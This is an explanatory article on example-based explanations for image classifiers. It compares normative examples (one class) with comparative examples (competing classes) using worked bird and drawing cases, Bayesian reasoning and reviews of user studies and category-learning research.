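# Normative and comparative examples: which class to show people when an AI labels an item

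## Background: how a classifier picks a label and finds examples to show

An image classifier is a computer program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as species of bird. Engineers train it on a large collection of labeled pictures, called the training set, rather than writing its rules by hand. It can then label new pictures. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which compute labels through long chains of arithmetic, and a person can't tell from the arithmetic why a picture got its label. Researchers in explainable AI look for other ways to explain labels, and one of the simplest is to show a few training pictures next to the new one so that the person can compare them. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, call these natural examples because they come straight from the training data and no second program has to generate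 them.

The designer of such an explanation must choose which class or classes the examples come from. Normative examples come from a single class, which the designer offers as the standard for the item, while comparative examples come from one or more competing classes.

### The scores behind a label

A classifier computes a score for every class on its list before it produces a label. In the usual design the network ends with one raw number per class, z₁, z₂ and so on, and a last step called softmax turns these into positive scores that add up to 1:

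pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the highest score becomes the label. CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs that researchers often use, has 200 species, so a classifier for it computes 200 scores per photograph. The table below gives invented scores for a photograph of an Elegant Tern, a seabird easily confused with the Caspian Tern.

| Class | Score | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Caspian Tern | 0.48 | predicted class |
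| Elegant Tern | 0.37 | true class |
| Common Tern | 0.09 | neither |
| the other 197 species together | 0.06 | neither |

The predicted class, or top-1 class, is the one with the highest score, and the true class is the one the bird belongs to. Here they differ, so the label is wrong. A user would normally see only the words "Caspian Tern", perhaps with "48%" beside them as a confidence score. The network outputs that figure, and it is not a measured chance that the label is right.

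When a classifier's label is wrong, the correct class often has one of the next-highest scores. An interface that shows only the label hides those scores. One of the several bird classifiers used in *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) ranked the true species first for 85.83 percent of the CUB-200 test photographs. The paper also reports that the true species is among the ten highest scores up to 98.63 percent of the time.

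### Distance and nearest neighbours

To find training pictures similar to a new one, a designer needs a measure of similarity. The crudest measure treats each picture as a list of pixel values and computes the distance between the lists. Poché and colleagues cite an objection from earlier work that distances between raw inputs give information about the data but almost none about the model. Two photographs of the same bird, one against sand and one against sky, would be far apart by this measure even if the network treated them almost alike.

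The usual remedy is to measure distance inside the network. A neural network processes a picture in layers, and each layer turns it into a new list of numbers. The lists near the end are the ones from which the network computes its class scores. Such a list fixes a position in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, and this is the representation space. For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the list commonly has 2,048 numbers. If h(x) stands for the list that belongs to picture x, the distance between two pictures is

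d(x, x′) = √( Σₖ (hₖ(x) − hₖ(x′))² )

which is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to many dimensions. Some researchers prefer cosine distance, which compares the directions of the two lists and ignores their lengths. The nearest neighbour of a new picture is the training picture at the smallest distance from it.

The idea of explaining a network's prediction by the input's nearest training examples goes back to the 1990s. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) gave it a modern form in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*. They compared each input with training points in the representations of every layer, and used the labels of the nearest points to estimate how well the training data supported a prediction. They also offered those neighbours as an explanation people could understand.

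Each layer has its own representation space, and the choice of layer affects how often the nearest training example has the label the network chose. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, took 1,000 test pictures from each of two standard collections, found the nearest training picture for each, and counted how often its label matched the network's. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, the match rose from 96.2 percent in the first layer to 99.8 percent in the last. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, it rose from 32.8 to 88.1 percent. The last layer is therefore the one to use. Even in that layer, about one CIFAR-10 picture in eight had a nearest neighbour whose label differed from the network's, so a designer who simply shows the nearest training picture will sometimes show an example from the wrong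 class, such as a dog for the label "cat".

Closeness is an even weaker guide when classes resemble one another. In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues re-ranked a bird classifier's most likely species using only the cosine similarity of features from the end of the network. Accuracy was 60.20 percent, compared with 85.83 percent using the classifier's own scores. They concluded that these features separate similar species poorly. The neighbours shown to people can therefore suggest a different species from the label, even when both come from the same network.

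A designer can search for neighbours in the whole training set or inside one class. Suppose the five training pictures closest to the tern photograph are, in order, a Caspian Tern, an Elegant Tern, a Caspian Tern, a Common Tern and a Caspian Tern. If the interface has room for three pictures, a search of the whole set returns two Caspian Terns and an Elegant Tern, while a search inside the predicted class returns three Caspian Terns. A search for the closest picture in each of the three highest-scoring classes returns one bird of each species. All three sets consist of nearest neighbours, but a user who saw only the Caspian Terns would have no hint that another species was a candidate.

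Researchers have built both kinds of search, and mixtures of them. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested a classifier that ranks the entire training set by distance and picks the most common class among the twenty nearest pictures. They explained the label by showing users at most five of those twenty, all from the predicted class. Users never saw any neighbours from other classes, though these had also counted in the vote. The method in *PCNN* instead takes the highest-scoring classes and finds the nearest training picture in each.

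Poché and colleagues point out that if the training set holds few pictures like the new one, even its nearest neighbour may be far from it. They also note that the person looking at the examples cannot see the representation space, whichever layer is used, and has to guess how the examples resemble the new picture. If two objects are both red and round, for example, a viewer may assume the colour matters when the network's output depends on the shape.

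### Why designers show examples at all

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, searched the technical literature for forms of explanation that people without AI training could follow, and kept twelve, including similar examples. They then tested these on 32 laypeople, using mock-ups of decisions in health, safety, finance and education. Similar examples were easy to grasp, since people could check a decision by analogy with a case in front of them. The drawback was that an example alone does not show which features are worth comparing.

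Examples also suit material that is hard to describe in words. A sentence about income can explain a loan decision, but the curve of a beak is hard to describe as briefly. The same is true of signals other than photographs. Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, built an interface that displays the nearest neighbours of an electrocardiogram, the trace of a heart's electrical activity.

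Companies also use this reasoning in their advice to designers. In *Guideline 11*, Microsoft asks designers to make clear why an AI system did what it did, and describes example-based explanation as one way to do so. It tells them to set criteria for similarity, retrieve the top examples "similar to the user's input", show a few and let the user ask for more. Microsoft recommends the method especially for images, audio and video. It warns against using similarity criteria that mean nothing to users and showing too many or too few examples.

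The guidance does not say which class the examples should come from. For the tern photograph, a designer could show three Caspian Terns, three Elegant Terns or a mixture and still follow it. This omission is common. Jin and colleagues define a similar example as one whose features resemble the item's, whether or not the system gives both the same label. Poché and colleagues do treat the matter as a serious problem. They argue that an example with a different label confuses people when it was meant to reassure them about the decision, though reassurance makes little sense when the decision is wrong.

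### Three things an explanation can change

Microsoft expects examples to build trust, help users understand particular decisions and let them predict what the system will do. Experiments measure these three effects separately.

Perceived capability is how capable users rate a system to be, and it can change even when the system's measured accuracy does not. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, recorded it as one of the outcomes on QuickDraw, an online game in which a program guesses what people are drawing.

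People's understanding of a system, especially of its mistakes, can be felt or tested. Experimenters measure felt understanding by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I understand this decision algorithm". They measure tested understanding by setting a task, such as predicting the system's output on a new item or saying when it will fail. In a test reported in *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), participants saw a picture with its correct label and predicted whether a two-class classifier would get it right. They predicted better when they could also see the picture's nearest neighbours in the network's representation space. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations of all kinds tend to raise felt understanding but have mixed effects on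 tested understanding.

Acceptance means going along with the label, which is desirable when the label is correct but is called over-reliance when it is wrong. Microsoft warns in its guideline that the mere presence of an explanation can increase people's trust and so lead them to rely on a system when it is wrong. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) describe the evidence on which styles of explanation do this as mixed, and ran a two-part experiment with 274 people to help clarify it.

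Examples could make a user feel she understands a label without helping her notice that it is wrong. For instance, a user looks at an Elegant Tern that the program has labeled "Caspian Tern", and sees three Caspian Terns with the same black cap and orange bill. She now feels she knows why the program chose that label, so she accepts it even though it is wrong.

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, observed something close to this in a task without pictures. Healthy volunteers imagined that they had diabetes and chose insulin doses with the help of a computer's advice. Some of them saw two past situations with each piece of advice, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which the alternative had. In terms of classes, that is an example from the predicted class and another from a competing class. The advice was right two times in three, and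 a practice round with feedback let everyone discover that it could be wrong. People who saw the examples followed the advice significantly more often than people who saw no explanation, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. In conversation afterwards, participants called the explanations useful and described the examples as inspiring trust. A separate experiment by the same team compared felt with tested understanding and found no significant correlation between them.

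Each of these experiments had only 45 participants, divided among three conditions, so it could have missed a modest improvement in decisions. The gap between how well participants felt they understood and how well they did when tested is easier to believe, because the much larger review by Rong and colleagues also reports that the two often differ.

### The accept-or-reject task

Most of the evidence on acceptance comes from the accept-or-reject task, which some papers call the distinction task. A person sees an item, the AI's label and some form of explanation, then says whether the label is right. The person does not have to name the correct class, so somebody who knows nothing about birds can take part.

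In the 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, volunteers recruited online practised on five items and then had to pass a short qualifying round without a mistake. Those who passed judged 30 pictures each, with the label and its confidence score in view. Some groups also saw nearest neighbours from the predicted class, and one group saw no neighbours. Before every bird trial, however, the experimenters showed everyone six representative photographs of the predicted species to introduce the label. The group "without explanations" had therefore also seen normative examples of a sort, so the comparison measures what closely matched examples add to typical ones.

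Experimenters can summarise the answers in two rates. Let p be the share of correct labels that a person accepts and q the share of wrong labels that the person rejects. Over-reliance is then 1 − q. If the AI is right on a share a of the items, the person's overall accuracy is

a·p + (1 − a)·q

The experimenter chooses the value of a. The 2022 study and *PCNN* each sampled 300 correctly labelled and 300 wrongly labelled pictures, which sets a at one half. Someone who says yes to every label then scores 50 percent. In ordinary use, with a classifier that is right 85.83 percent of the time, the same person would score 85.83 percent.

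Changing the share of AI labels that are correct can reverse which users are more accurate. Suppose a trusting user accepts 95 percent of correct labels and rejects 30 percent of wrong ones, while a cautious user accepts 80 percent and rejects 50 percent. In a test where half the labels are correct, the cautious user is right 65 percent of the time and the trusting user 62.5 percent. If the AI is right nine times in ten, the trusting user is right 88.5 percent of the time and the cautious user 77 percent. An explanation that makes people more cautious can therefore raise accuracy in the laboratory but lower it in use. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed error is compared with a needless rejection, and the two are seldom equally serious on a chest X-ray.

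## What makes an example normative or comparative

The terms "normative" and "comparative" come from Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, who used them for two kinds of example they showed to QuickDraw players. Each term describes a way of searching the training set, so its exact definition is a rule for selecting examples.

### The selection rules

Let D be the training set and D_c the part of it with the label c, so that D_pear holds every training drawing labeled "pear". The designer first settles on a class s as the standard for the new item x. A normative rule returns items from D_s alone. A comparative rule returns items from D_c for one or more competing classes c, and s is never one of them. If the designer wants the closest items, which is usual, the rules are:

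- normative: the k items x′ in D_s with the smallest distance d(x, x′)
- comparative: for each competing class c, the item x′ in D_c with the smallest distance d(x, x′)

An open search returns the k nearest items in all of D. It has no standard, so its results as a set are neither normative nor comparative.

Suppose the drawing game asks a user to draw an avocado. She draws a plain outline, narrow at the top, without the stone. The classifier gives pear 0.48, avocado 0.31 and potato 0.12, and the other classes share the remaining 0.09. The predicted class is pear, but the true class is avocado.

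An open search for the ten nearest drawings might return six pears, three avocados and a potato. This mix shows the user that drawings much like hers have different labels in the training set. She would learn something even from ten pears, since the search could have returned avocados. She would learn much less from ten pears returned by a normative search of D_pear, because that search can return only pears. The pictures might be identical in both cases, so she has to know the search rule to interpret them. In their electrocardiogram interface, Suresh and colleagues show aggregate information about the nearest neighbours as well as the neighbours themselves, and such a summary can save the user from counting labels.

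### Which class serves as the standard

The choice of s depends on what the designer knows. In the drawing game, the software has a record of the prompt. *Towards an Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Sketched Diagram Recognition* (Singh, Imtiaz and Blagojevic, 2023) describes the QuickDraw rule, in which normative examples come from the ground-truth target class and comparative examples come from the closest predicted classes. The user who left out the stone would get avocados as her normative examples, and pears and potatoes as her comparative ones. Microsoft's *Image recognition*, a captioned screenshot from the game, describes the avocado set as drawings that taught the system what an avocado looks like. Google captions the lookalikes "It thought your drawing looked more like these" after a failed guess and "It also thought your drawing looked like these" after a successful one.

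A decision aid has no record of the correct class. A doctor consults one because she doesn't yet have the diagnosis, so the designer has only the classifier's output and usually takes the predicted class as the standard, s. Nguyen and colleagues list seven earlier studies in which users saw examples only from that class. Given the same drawing and no prompt, such an aid would show pears as the standard and any avocados as a contrast.

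The table follows both conventions through the wrong guess and through a right one, in which pear and avocado swap scores.

| Guess | Drawings shown | Role of their class | Name in the drawing game | Name in a decision aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "avocado" (right) | avocados | predicted and true | normative | normative |
| "avocado" (right) | pears, potatoes | neither | comparative | comparative |
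| "pear" (wrong) | avocados | true | normative | comparative |
| "pear" (wrong) | pears | predicted | comparative | normative |
| "pear" (wrong) | potatoes | neither | comparative | comparative |

When the AI's guess is right, the two conventions agree. When it is wrong, examples of the true class are normative and examples of the predicted class are comparative in the game, and these names are swapped in the aid.

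Whether normative examples come from the true class or the predicted class matters when the label is wrong, which is also the only time over-reliance arises. A designer might read that normative examples did well after failed guesses in QuickDraw and add them to an aid for reading X-rays. On every error, her users will see examples of the predicted class, which QuickDraw showed players as a contrast. She can't show the true class as the game did, because software that could identify it would not need the classifier. Her users also don't know the true class in advance, whereas QuickDraw players know what they are trying to draw.

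Nguyen and colleagues use both conventions within one system. *PCNN* adds a second network to the classifier, which predicts whether two photographs show the same species. To train this network, they paired each training photograph with close neighbours from its true species and with the nearest photograph from each of the other species among the classifier's ten highest-scoring species. They could use the true species as the standard because the training photographs were labelled, but a new photograph has no label, so the examples shown to users start from the predicted species.

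A designer could also choose the contrasting class based on what the person is likely to think. Buçinca and colleagues (2025) propose explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the answer a human would probably have given. Their explanations compare features, not examples, but the same idea would work with examples. If most people took the drawing for a light bulb, light bulbs would be a sensible contrast even if their score were close to zero. They wouldn't be comparative examples as defined here, because a class with such a low score is not a competing class.

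### Counterfactuals

Researchers sometimes call comparative examples counterfactuals, and the two overlap. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, give a formal definition. Let b be the classifier and I an image for which b(I) = y. Another image I′ is a candidate counterfactual if b(I′) = y′, where y′ is a contrasting class. That condition alone would admit any picture with a different label, so most methods also require I′ to be close to I. An influential one, Min-Edit, alters the original image to make this sum as small as possible:

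(bₜ(I′) − pₜ)² + λ‖I − I′‖₁

Here bₜ(I′) is the score of the wanted class, pₜ is the target score, and the last term sums the changes to all the pixels. The constant λ sets how heavily those changes count. For the drawing labeled "pear", with avocado as the wanted class, the result would be the user's own drawing with a small alteration, ideally a circle for the stone, that changes the label to "avocado".

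A comparative example would be somebody else's unedited drawing of an avocado. It may differ from her drawing in size, tilt and outline as well as in the stone, so she can't tell which change would have altered the label. The edited drawing isolates such a change, but it may not look like anything a person would draw. Delaney and colleagues cite a finding that in some domains 30 percent of the counterfactuals from such methods can fall outside the range of realistic data. They also note that pixel changes too small to see can sometimes flip a label. In *AIDE*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) call counterfactuals "imaginary instances" and argue that they are in fact feature-based explanations.

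The nearest unlike neighbour, the closest training item from a different class, can serve as either a counterfactual or a comparative example. The earliest counterfactual methods used these real items and worked badly when the training set contained nothing close enough. If the nearest unlike neighbour of the drawing labeled "pear" is an avocado, a decision aid could present the avocado equally well as either type of example.

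When the AI mislabels an item, the word "counterfactual" is ambiguous in the same way as "normative". Delaney and colleagues apply it to QuickDraw's comparative drawings, the pears and potatoes. In their main experiment, they showed 42 people handwritten digits that a network had mislabeled, such as a 5 labeled "3". They gave participants both labels and asked them to edit the digits to help the program label them correctly. The counterfactual class in that task is the true class, which supplied the normative examples in QuickDraw.

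### Prototypes

The participants who edited digits made meaningful changes that were larger than necessary and brought the digit closer to a prototype of the correct class. Prototypes are therefore relevant to contrasts as well as to standards, and one cannot tell from the word "prototype" which class an example comes from.

A designer chooses which class to search and, separately, which item to take from it. She could take the pear nearest to the drawing or the most typical pear, and she has the same choice among avocados. The nearest avocado may well be an odd one, narrow at the top and without a stone, while a typical avocado probably has the stone. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a normative use of prototypes, in which a designer can explain why a classifier labeled an image "cat" by showing what the classifier treats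 as prototypical cats. If a decision aid had labeled the drawing "pear", typical potatoes would also be prototypes, but comparative ones.

Researchers also define typicality in different ways. Jin and colleagues choose the item that the classifier scores highest for the class. MMD-critic, which Delaney and colleagues used, picks a small set of items whose distribution matches that of the data as closely as possible, so it could return several different styles of avocado. One of the counterfactual methods that Delaney and colleagues tested averages the representations of the five items in the contrasting class that are nearest the new item. This "prototype" changes with every new item, and because it is an average, no training picture corresponds to it.

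### How EUCA renames the QuickDraw examples

In *EUCA*, Jin and colleagues classify examples by comparing their features and the classifier's predictions for them with those of the new item. A similar example has similar features and may have any prediction. A typical example has the same prediction and may have any features. A counterfactual example has similar features but a different prediction. These definitions don't use the true class.

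Jin and colleagues call the normative examples "similar" and the comparative ones "counterfactual" in their summary of the QuickDraw experiment. These names fit when the AI guesses correctly. If it correctly labels a drawing "avocado", the normative examples are other avocados, which share that label, and the comparative examples are pears, which don't.

After a wrong guess, the new names conflict with their own definitions. The classifier has labeled the drawing "pear". Under the new names, the pears are counterfactual examples, but they share the drawing's prediction, and counterfactual examples must have a different one. The avocados fit that definition because they have similar features and a different prediction. Both sets also count as similar examples, since that category allows any prediction, so the name "similar" doesn't distinguish them.

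In the experiment, the benefits of normative examples appeared after failed guesses, when the examples came from the class the system had failed to recognise. This fact mattered most in the experiment, but it isn't clear from the names. Someone who reads only this summary could easily conclude, wrongly, that people thought better of the system when they saw examples that shared its label.

Another, smaller mismatch is that *EUCA* uses the classifier's prediction for each example, while the selection rules use the example's label in the training set. If the classifier misclassifies a training drawing of an avocado as a pear, the drawing counts as a pear under *EUCA* but as an avocado under the selection rules.

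### Hard cases

With only two classes, the competing class is always the other one. A spam filter that shows neighbours from both classes therefore always includes the true class, and a user who sees that the label is wrong also knows the right one. The number of classes may also affect how useful a contrast is. In *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021), medical experts and laypeople sorted lesions into eight classes with the help of exemplars, which share the lesion's label, and counter-exemplars, which don't. Both groups found the exemplars more helpful. The paper suggests that this was because there were eight classes, and that with two, both kinds might matter about equally. This conjecture is plausible because a counter-exemplar in an eight-class task illustrates only one of seven alternatives.

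Even with two classes, an example's class doesn't determine what it is evidence for. Nematov and colleagues rank training items by influence, which is how much the classifier's error on the new item would change if the training item had been missing from D. They estimate influence because retraining the classifier once per item would take too much computation. An item supports the prediction if removing it would increase the error, and opposes the prediction if removing it would reduce the error. Items from either class can support or oppose the prediction. If the filter has marked a message as spam, one legitimate message from the training set may help to show why the new message is not legitimate, while another shows why it might be. Both are comparative examples, and a user who sees them side by side may not realise that one supports the prediction and the other opposes it.

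*AIDE* chooses among these groups according to the situation. For a correct prediction, it shows supporting items from both classes. For an ambiguous one, it contrasts support for the predicted class with support for the other class, and for a wrong one, it draws on all the groups. Someone therefore has to specify which situation applies. This suits an engineer investigating a known error, but a user who already knows the label is wrong doesn't need examples to avoid accepting it.

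A true class with a very low score causes a different problem. If avocado scores only 0.01, behind pear, potato and a dozen others, the game still shows avocados as the standard, because it relies on the prompt. A decision aid that takes one picture from each of the three highest classes shows no avocado, so the true class is missing from both its normative and its comparative examples. A longer list makes this rarer, but by Nguyen and colleagues' figures, even a list of ten misses the true species for about 79 of the 5,794 test photographs of birds. Their users saw only five species at a time, and a list of five misses at least as many.

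A fixed list also misleads when the classifier is confident. If pear scored 0.97, the next two classes would still appear as competitors, even though the classifier had scored them near zero. A designer could instead require a minimum score, say 0.10. That rule selects avocado and potato as contrasts to pear in the original case and nothing in the confident case. But if a label scored 0.97 and was wrong, the user would see no contrast when they most needed one.

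The last hard case is an item that belongs to no class on the list. QuickDraw covers a few hundred concepts, and someone could give its classifier a drawing of something else. Some class still gets the highest score, so a decision aid uses that predicted class as its standard. Both rules then return pictures, all from wrong classes. An open search also finds neighbours, since some training item is always the nearest. A large distance might reveal the problem, but the pictures alone don't. In the game, the prompt always names a listed class, so a player who scribbles when asked for an avocado will still see avocados as the standard.

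Nematov and colleagues count items that fit no class clearly, and training items with the wrong label, as outliers. A new outlier tends to get low scores, and good examples for it are hard to choose. Outliers in the training set strongly affect where the boundary between classes falls, so methods that rank examples by influence tend to select them as explanations for almost any item. A search by distance within one class can also return mislabeled items, because D_avocado contains whatever has the label "avocado". QuickDraw invites players to add their drawings to its public data set, so one player's scribble could later be shown to another player as an example of what an avocado looks like.

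## What people can learn from examples of one category and of several

The viewer has to judge from the pictures whether the label is right. If all the pictures come from the predicted class, they may not help her much, because the search selected them for their resemblance to the item.

### The likelihood argument

The argument concerns a decision aid, where normative examples come from the predicted class and nobody has confirmed the true one. It has four premises:

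1. The search returns the members of the predicted class that lie closest to the new item, so they will usually look similar to it.
2. Classifiers mostly confuse classes that look alike, so these examples will usually look similar even when the label is wrong.
3. An observation that is almost as likely when a claim is false as when it is true should hardly change anyone's belief in the claim.
4. An item usually looks more like examples of its true class than like examples of another class.

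The first three premises imply that a viewer who finds the item similar to examples of the predicted class has learned little about whether the label is right. Together with the fourth, they imply that she could learn more by also looking at examples of a competing class and judging which class fits the item better.

The third premise is a consequence of Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to apply to odds:

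odds after = odds before × P(observation if label right) / P(observation if label wrong)

Suppose the label "Caspian Tern" has a 70 percent chance of being right, so the odds are 7 to 3. The viewer sees examples of Caspian Terns only. She will find them similar to the photograph with probability 0.9 if the label is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. If she finds them similar, the odds are multiplied by 9/7 and become 9 to 3, so her belief in the label rises from 70 to 75 percent.

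Now suppose she sees a Caspian Tern and an Elegant Tern. She will find the Elegant Tern closer with probability 0.2 if the label is right and 0.8 if it is wrong. If she finds it closer, the odds that the label is right fall by a factor of four, to 7 to 12, and her belief in the label drops to 37 percent. The table also shows the other two judgements she could make.

| Classes shown | Viewer's judgement | Probability if label right | Probability if label wrong | Belief afterwards |
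|---|---|---|---|---|
| predicted only | similar | 0.9 | 0.7 | 75% |
| predicted only | not similar | 0.1 | 0.3 | 44% |
| predicted and competing | predicted class closer | 0.8 | 0.2 | 90% |
| predicted and competing | competing class closer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 37% |

Examples from the predicted class can help, since a poor match should make the viewer doubt the label. But only 30 percent of wrong labels produce a poor match. If she accepts a label whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, she will accept 70 percent of wrong labels with examples from the predicted class alone and 20 percent with examples from both classes. Her overall accuracy will be 72 percent in the first case and 80 percent in the second, compared with 70 percent if she accepts every label.

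This advantage depends on how often the AI is right. If a label has a 90 percent chance of being right and she finds the item closer to the competing class, the chance that the label is right is still 69 percent. If she only wants to be right as often as possible, she should accept the label whatever she sees, and neither set of examples will improve her accuracy. The comparison would still matter if accepting a wrong label were much worse than rejecting a correct one.

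### What the argument assumes

The examples help only if the viewer can see the relevant difference. If she can't tell the two terns apart, she will pick the Elegant Tern half the time whether the label is right or wrong, and her belief should stay at 70 percent. The figure of 0.8 may be optimistic because wrong labels are most common on items that look like members of the wrong class, and a bird that misled the classifier could easily mislead a person too.

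The true class also has to be among those shown. If the photograph is of a Common Tern and the viewer sees only Caspian and Elegant Terns, finding the Caspian Tern closer will mistakenly reassure her. Suppose the true class is missing for half of all wrong labels, and in those cases she prefers the competing class only 30 percent of the time. Finding the predicted class closer should then raise her belief in the label to 81 percent rather than 90. Showing more classes, as Nguyen and colleagues did with birds, reduces this risk but gives the viewer more pictures to compare.

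The second premise also depends on the search for nearest neighbours. If the designer showed typical Caspian Terns instead of the closest ones, the viewer might find them similar with probability 0.8 if the label is right and 0.4 if it is wrong. A match would raise her belief that the label is right to 82 percent. Some of the weakness of normative examples therefore comes from choosing the closest items rather than from showing a single class.

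None of this applies to a player in the drawing game, who already knows the true class.

### Comparing pairs and comparing whole categories

Psychologists have long studied whether people notice the differences between categories. They distinguish within-category comparison, in which people compare items with the same label, from between-category comparison, in which the items have different labels. Looking at normative examples resembles the first, and looking at comparative examples the second.

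*Effects of Explanation and Comparison on Category Learning* (Edwards, Williams and Lombrozo, 2013) used eight cartoon robots, four labeled "Glorp" and four labeled "Drent". Two rules sorted all eight correctly. Glorps had pointed feet and a longer right antenna, while Drents had flat feet and a longer left antenna. Two other rules, such as rectangular versus round bodies, were more obvious but sorted only six correctly. Online participants answered written prompts about the robots for a fixed time and then listed any patterns they had noticed.

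In an experiment with 161 people, some participants described similarities and differences within pairs from the same category, and others within pairs from different categories. The type of pair made no significant difference to how many people found a perfect rule. In another experiment, with 193 people, those who compared all four robots in each category at once found a perfect rule significantly more often than those who compared same-category pairs. The abstract describes this group comparison as more effective than either kind of pair, but the experiment didn't include different-category pairs, so that half of the claim relies on a comparison across experiments.

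Seeing a larger group of examples might help people notice what members of a category share. Every robot had feet of a different shape, so a person who compared two Glorps would probably conclude that feet didn't matter. Someone who looked at all four could notice that the feet were all pointed at the bottom. A person shown a single normative example could make the same mistake, because the example may differ from the new item in ways that are normal for the class.

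The evidence for the advantage of group comparison is not very strong. Edwards, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation recruits comparison in a category-learning task*, found the advantage again in an experiment with 497 people. In their next experiment, with 284 people, the difference was in the same direction but far from significant. In the larger experiment, people prompted to compare both within and across categories were not significantly more likely to find a perfect rule than people prompted to compare only within categories. People who said they had made more between-category comparisons were more likely to find such a rule, but this is a correlation, and they may have spotted the rule first and then checked it against the other category.

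The experimenters changed what people were asked to do with the pictures, but all eight robots stayed on the screen in every condition. Participants given a within-category prompt could still look at the other category, so the robot experiments are weak evidence about what happens when an interface leaves a class out.

### Pairs from the same class or from different classes

Higgins and Ross (2011), in *Comparisons in Category Learning*, came closer to that situation by showing at most two items at a time. In their first experiment, 40 students learned to tell apart two species of cartoon alien. On each of 24 trials, they saw two labeled aliens and listed their similarities and differences. Half the students always saw two of the same species, and half always saw one of each. When they later classified single aliens, the students who had seen one of each were right 70 percent of the time,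 and the others 60 percent.

Their second experiment used photographs of six families of birds, including finches, warblers and thrushes. On each trial, 48 students saw a labeled bird and chose between two family names for another bird. They were not told to compare the birds. For three of the families, the other bird always belonged to the same family as the labeled one, and for the other three it always belonged to a different family. The students then classified new birds. They scored 42 percent on families learned through different-family pairs and 36 percent on the others, compared with 17 percent expected from guessing. The advantage was about the same whether the two birds appeared together or one after the other.

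The result was reversed for mathematics problems. Students who had compared two problems of the same type later chose the right formula 83 percent of the time, against 54 percent for students who had compared problems of different types. Higgins and Ross suggest that same-class comparison helps when people have to look past the surface to find what the members share, and that different-class comparison helps when the defining features are visible. The mathematics result is only slight evidence for this because it comes from 12 students. The bird and alien results are firmer and closer to image classification, but the gains are six and ten percentage points, much less than readers might expect from the invented numbers for the terns.

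*Comparison processes in category learning* takes the opposing view, arguing on theoretical grounds that in most everyday situations, people can learn far more by comparing members of one class than by comparing members of two. Suppose, for example, that a single feature defines a species. If two Caspian Terns differ in the shade of their backs, then shade can't be the defining feature. But if a Caspian Tern and an Elegant Tern differ in shade, size and bill, any of the three could be the defining feature.

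People also seem to find same-class pairs easier to use. In *Classification with positive and negative equivalence constraints*, Hammer, Hertz and colleagues (2007) gave people pairs of objects and told them whether the two belonged to the same class or to different classes. Even when both kinds of pair contained the same amount of information, the researchers found dramatic differences in how usable they were. People used the same-class pairs intuitively and quite efficiently.

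This affects the assumption that the viewer can see the relevant difference, but it doesn't refute the likelihood argument, because working out what defines a class is a different task from deciding which of two classes an item fits. A viewer shown one Caspian Tern and one Elegant Tern will notice several differences but may not know which are specific to the two photographs. With three of each, she could see which differences hold across all the photographs. If the interface has room for six pictures, it may be better to show three from each of two classes than one from each of six, provided the true class is one of the two.

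What people learn from examples also depends on what they look for in them. Ichien and Kan (2025), in *Comparisons promote a tradeoff between generalization and individuation*, showed 352 people pairs of paintings, each pair by a single artist. Half the participants described a similarity between the two paintings and half described a difference. Those who had looked for similarities were slightly better at judging whether a new painting was by one of the artists they had seen (68 versus 64 percent). In a second experiment of the same size, those who had looked for differences were slightly better at recognising the individual paintings (80 versus 78 percent). A viewer who searches normative examples for differences from the new item may therefore notice details of single pictures that are irrelevant to the class.

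### Mixed and grouped examples

A larger body of research varies the order in which learners see examples, showing them either all the examples of one category before the next or a sequence that switches between categories. Many later studies copied a design by Kornell and Bjork, which Brunmair and Richter (2019) describe in *Similarity matters*. Participants saw six landscapes by each of 12 artists. Each painting appeared for three seconds with the artist's name below it. For six of the artists, all the paintings by one artist were shown together, and the paintings of the other six artists were mixed. Participants were better at matching new paintings to the artists whose work they had seen mixed.

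Brunmair and Richter pooled 59 such studies and found that mixing improved learning by 0.42 standard deviations on average. The benefit was 0.67 for paintings and 0.34 for mathematics, but for words, grouping was better by 0.39. Mixing helped more when the categories resembled each other and when the members of each category varied. Some bird species look alike, and the birds within each often vary, so contrast should help people most with the classes a classifier is most likely to confuse.

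Mixing categories may help partly because it puts more time between examples of the same category, and spacing out practice can improve memory even without contrast. The eye-tracking study *What Is the Mechanism Underlying the Interleaving Effect in Category Induction* supports contrast as the explanation, but it also cites an experiment with geometry problems in which spacing accounted for most of the effect. An AI user who sees all the pictures at once gets no spacing, so can benefit only from contrast.

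The choice of contrasting category also matters. Jacoby, Massey and Kellman (2024), in *Adaptively triggered comparisons enhance perceptual category learning*, taught students to name 22 unfamiliar men from varying photographs. Whenever a student had confused the same two men twice, the program showed photographs of both side by side and asked which one was, for example, Alexander. Students who got these comparisons needed an average of 256 trials to learn all the faces, while those who got about as many comparisons with a randomly chosen second face needed 329. A week later, both groups remembered the names about equally well.

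The students differed widely in which faces they confused. Of the 231 possible pairs, 212 were confused by at least one student, but only two were confused by at least half of them. This is a problem for a decision aid that takes its comparative examples from the classes with the classifier's next-highest scores, since a particular user may never have considered those classes.

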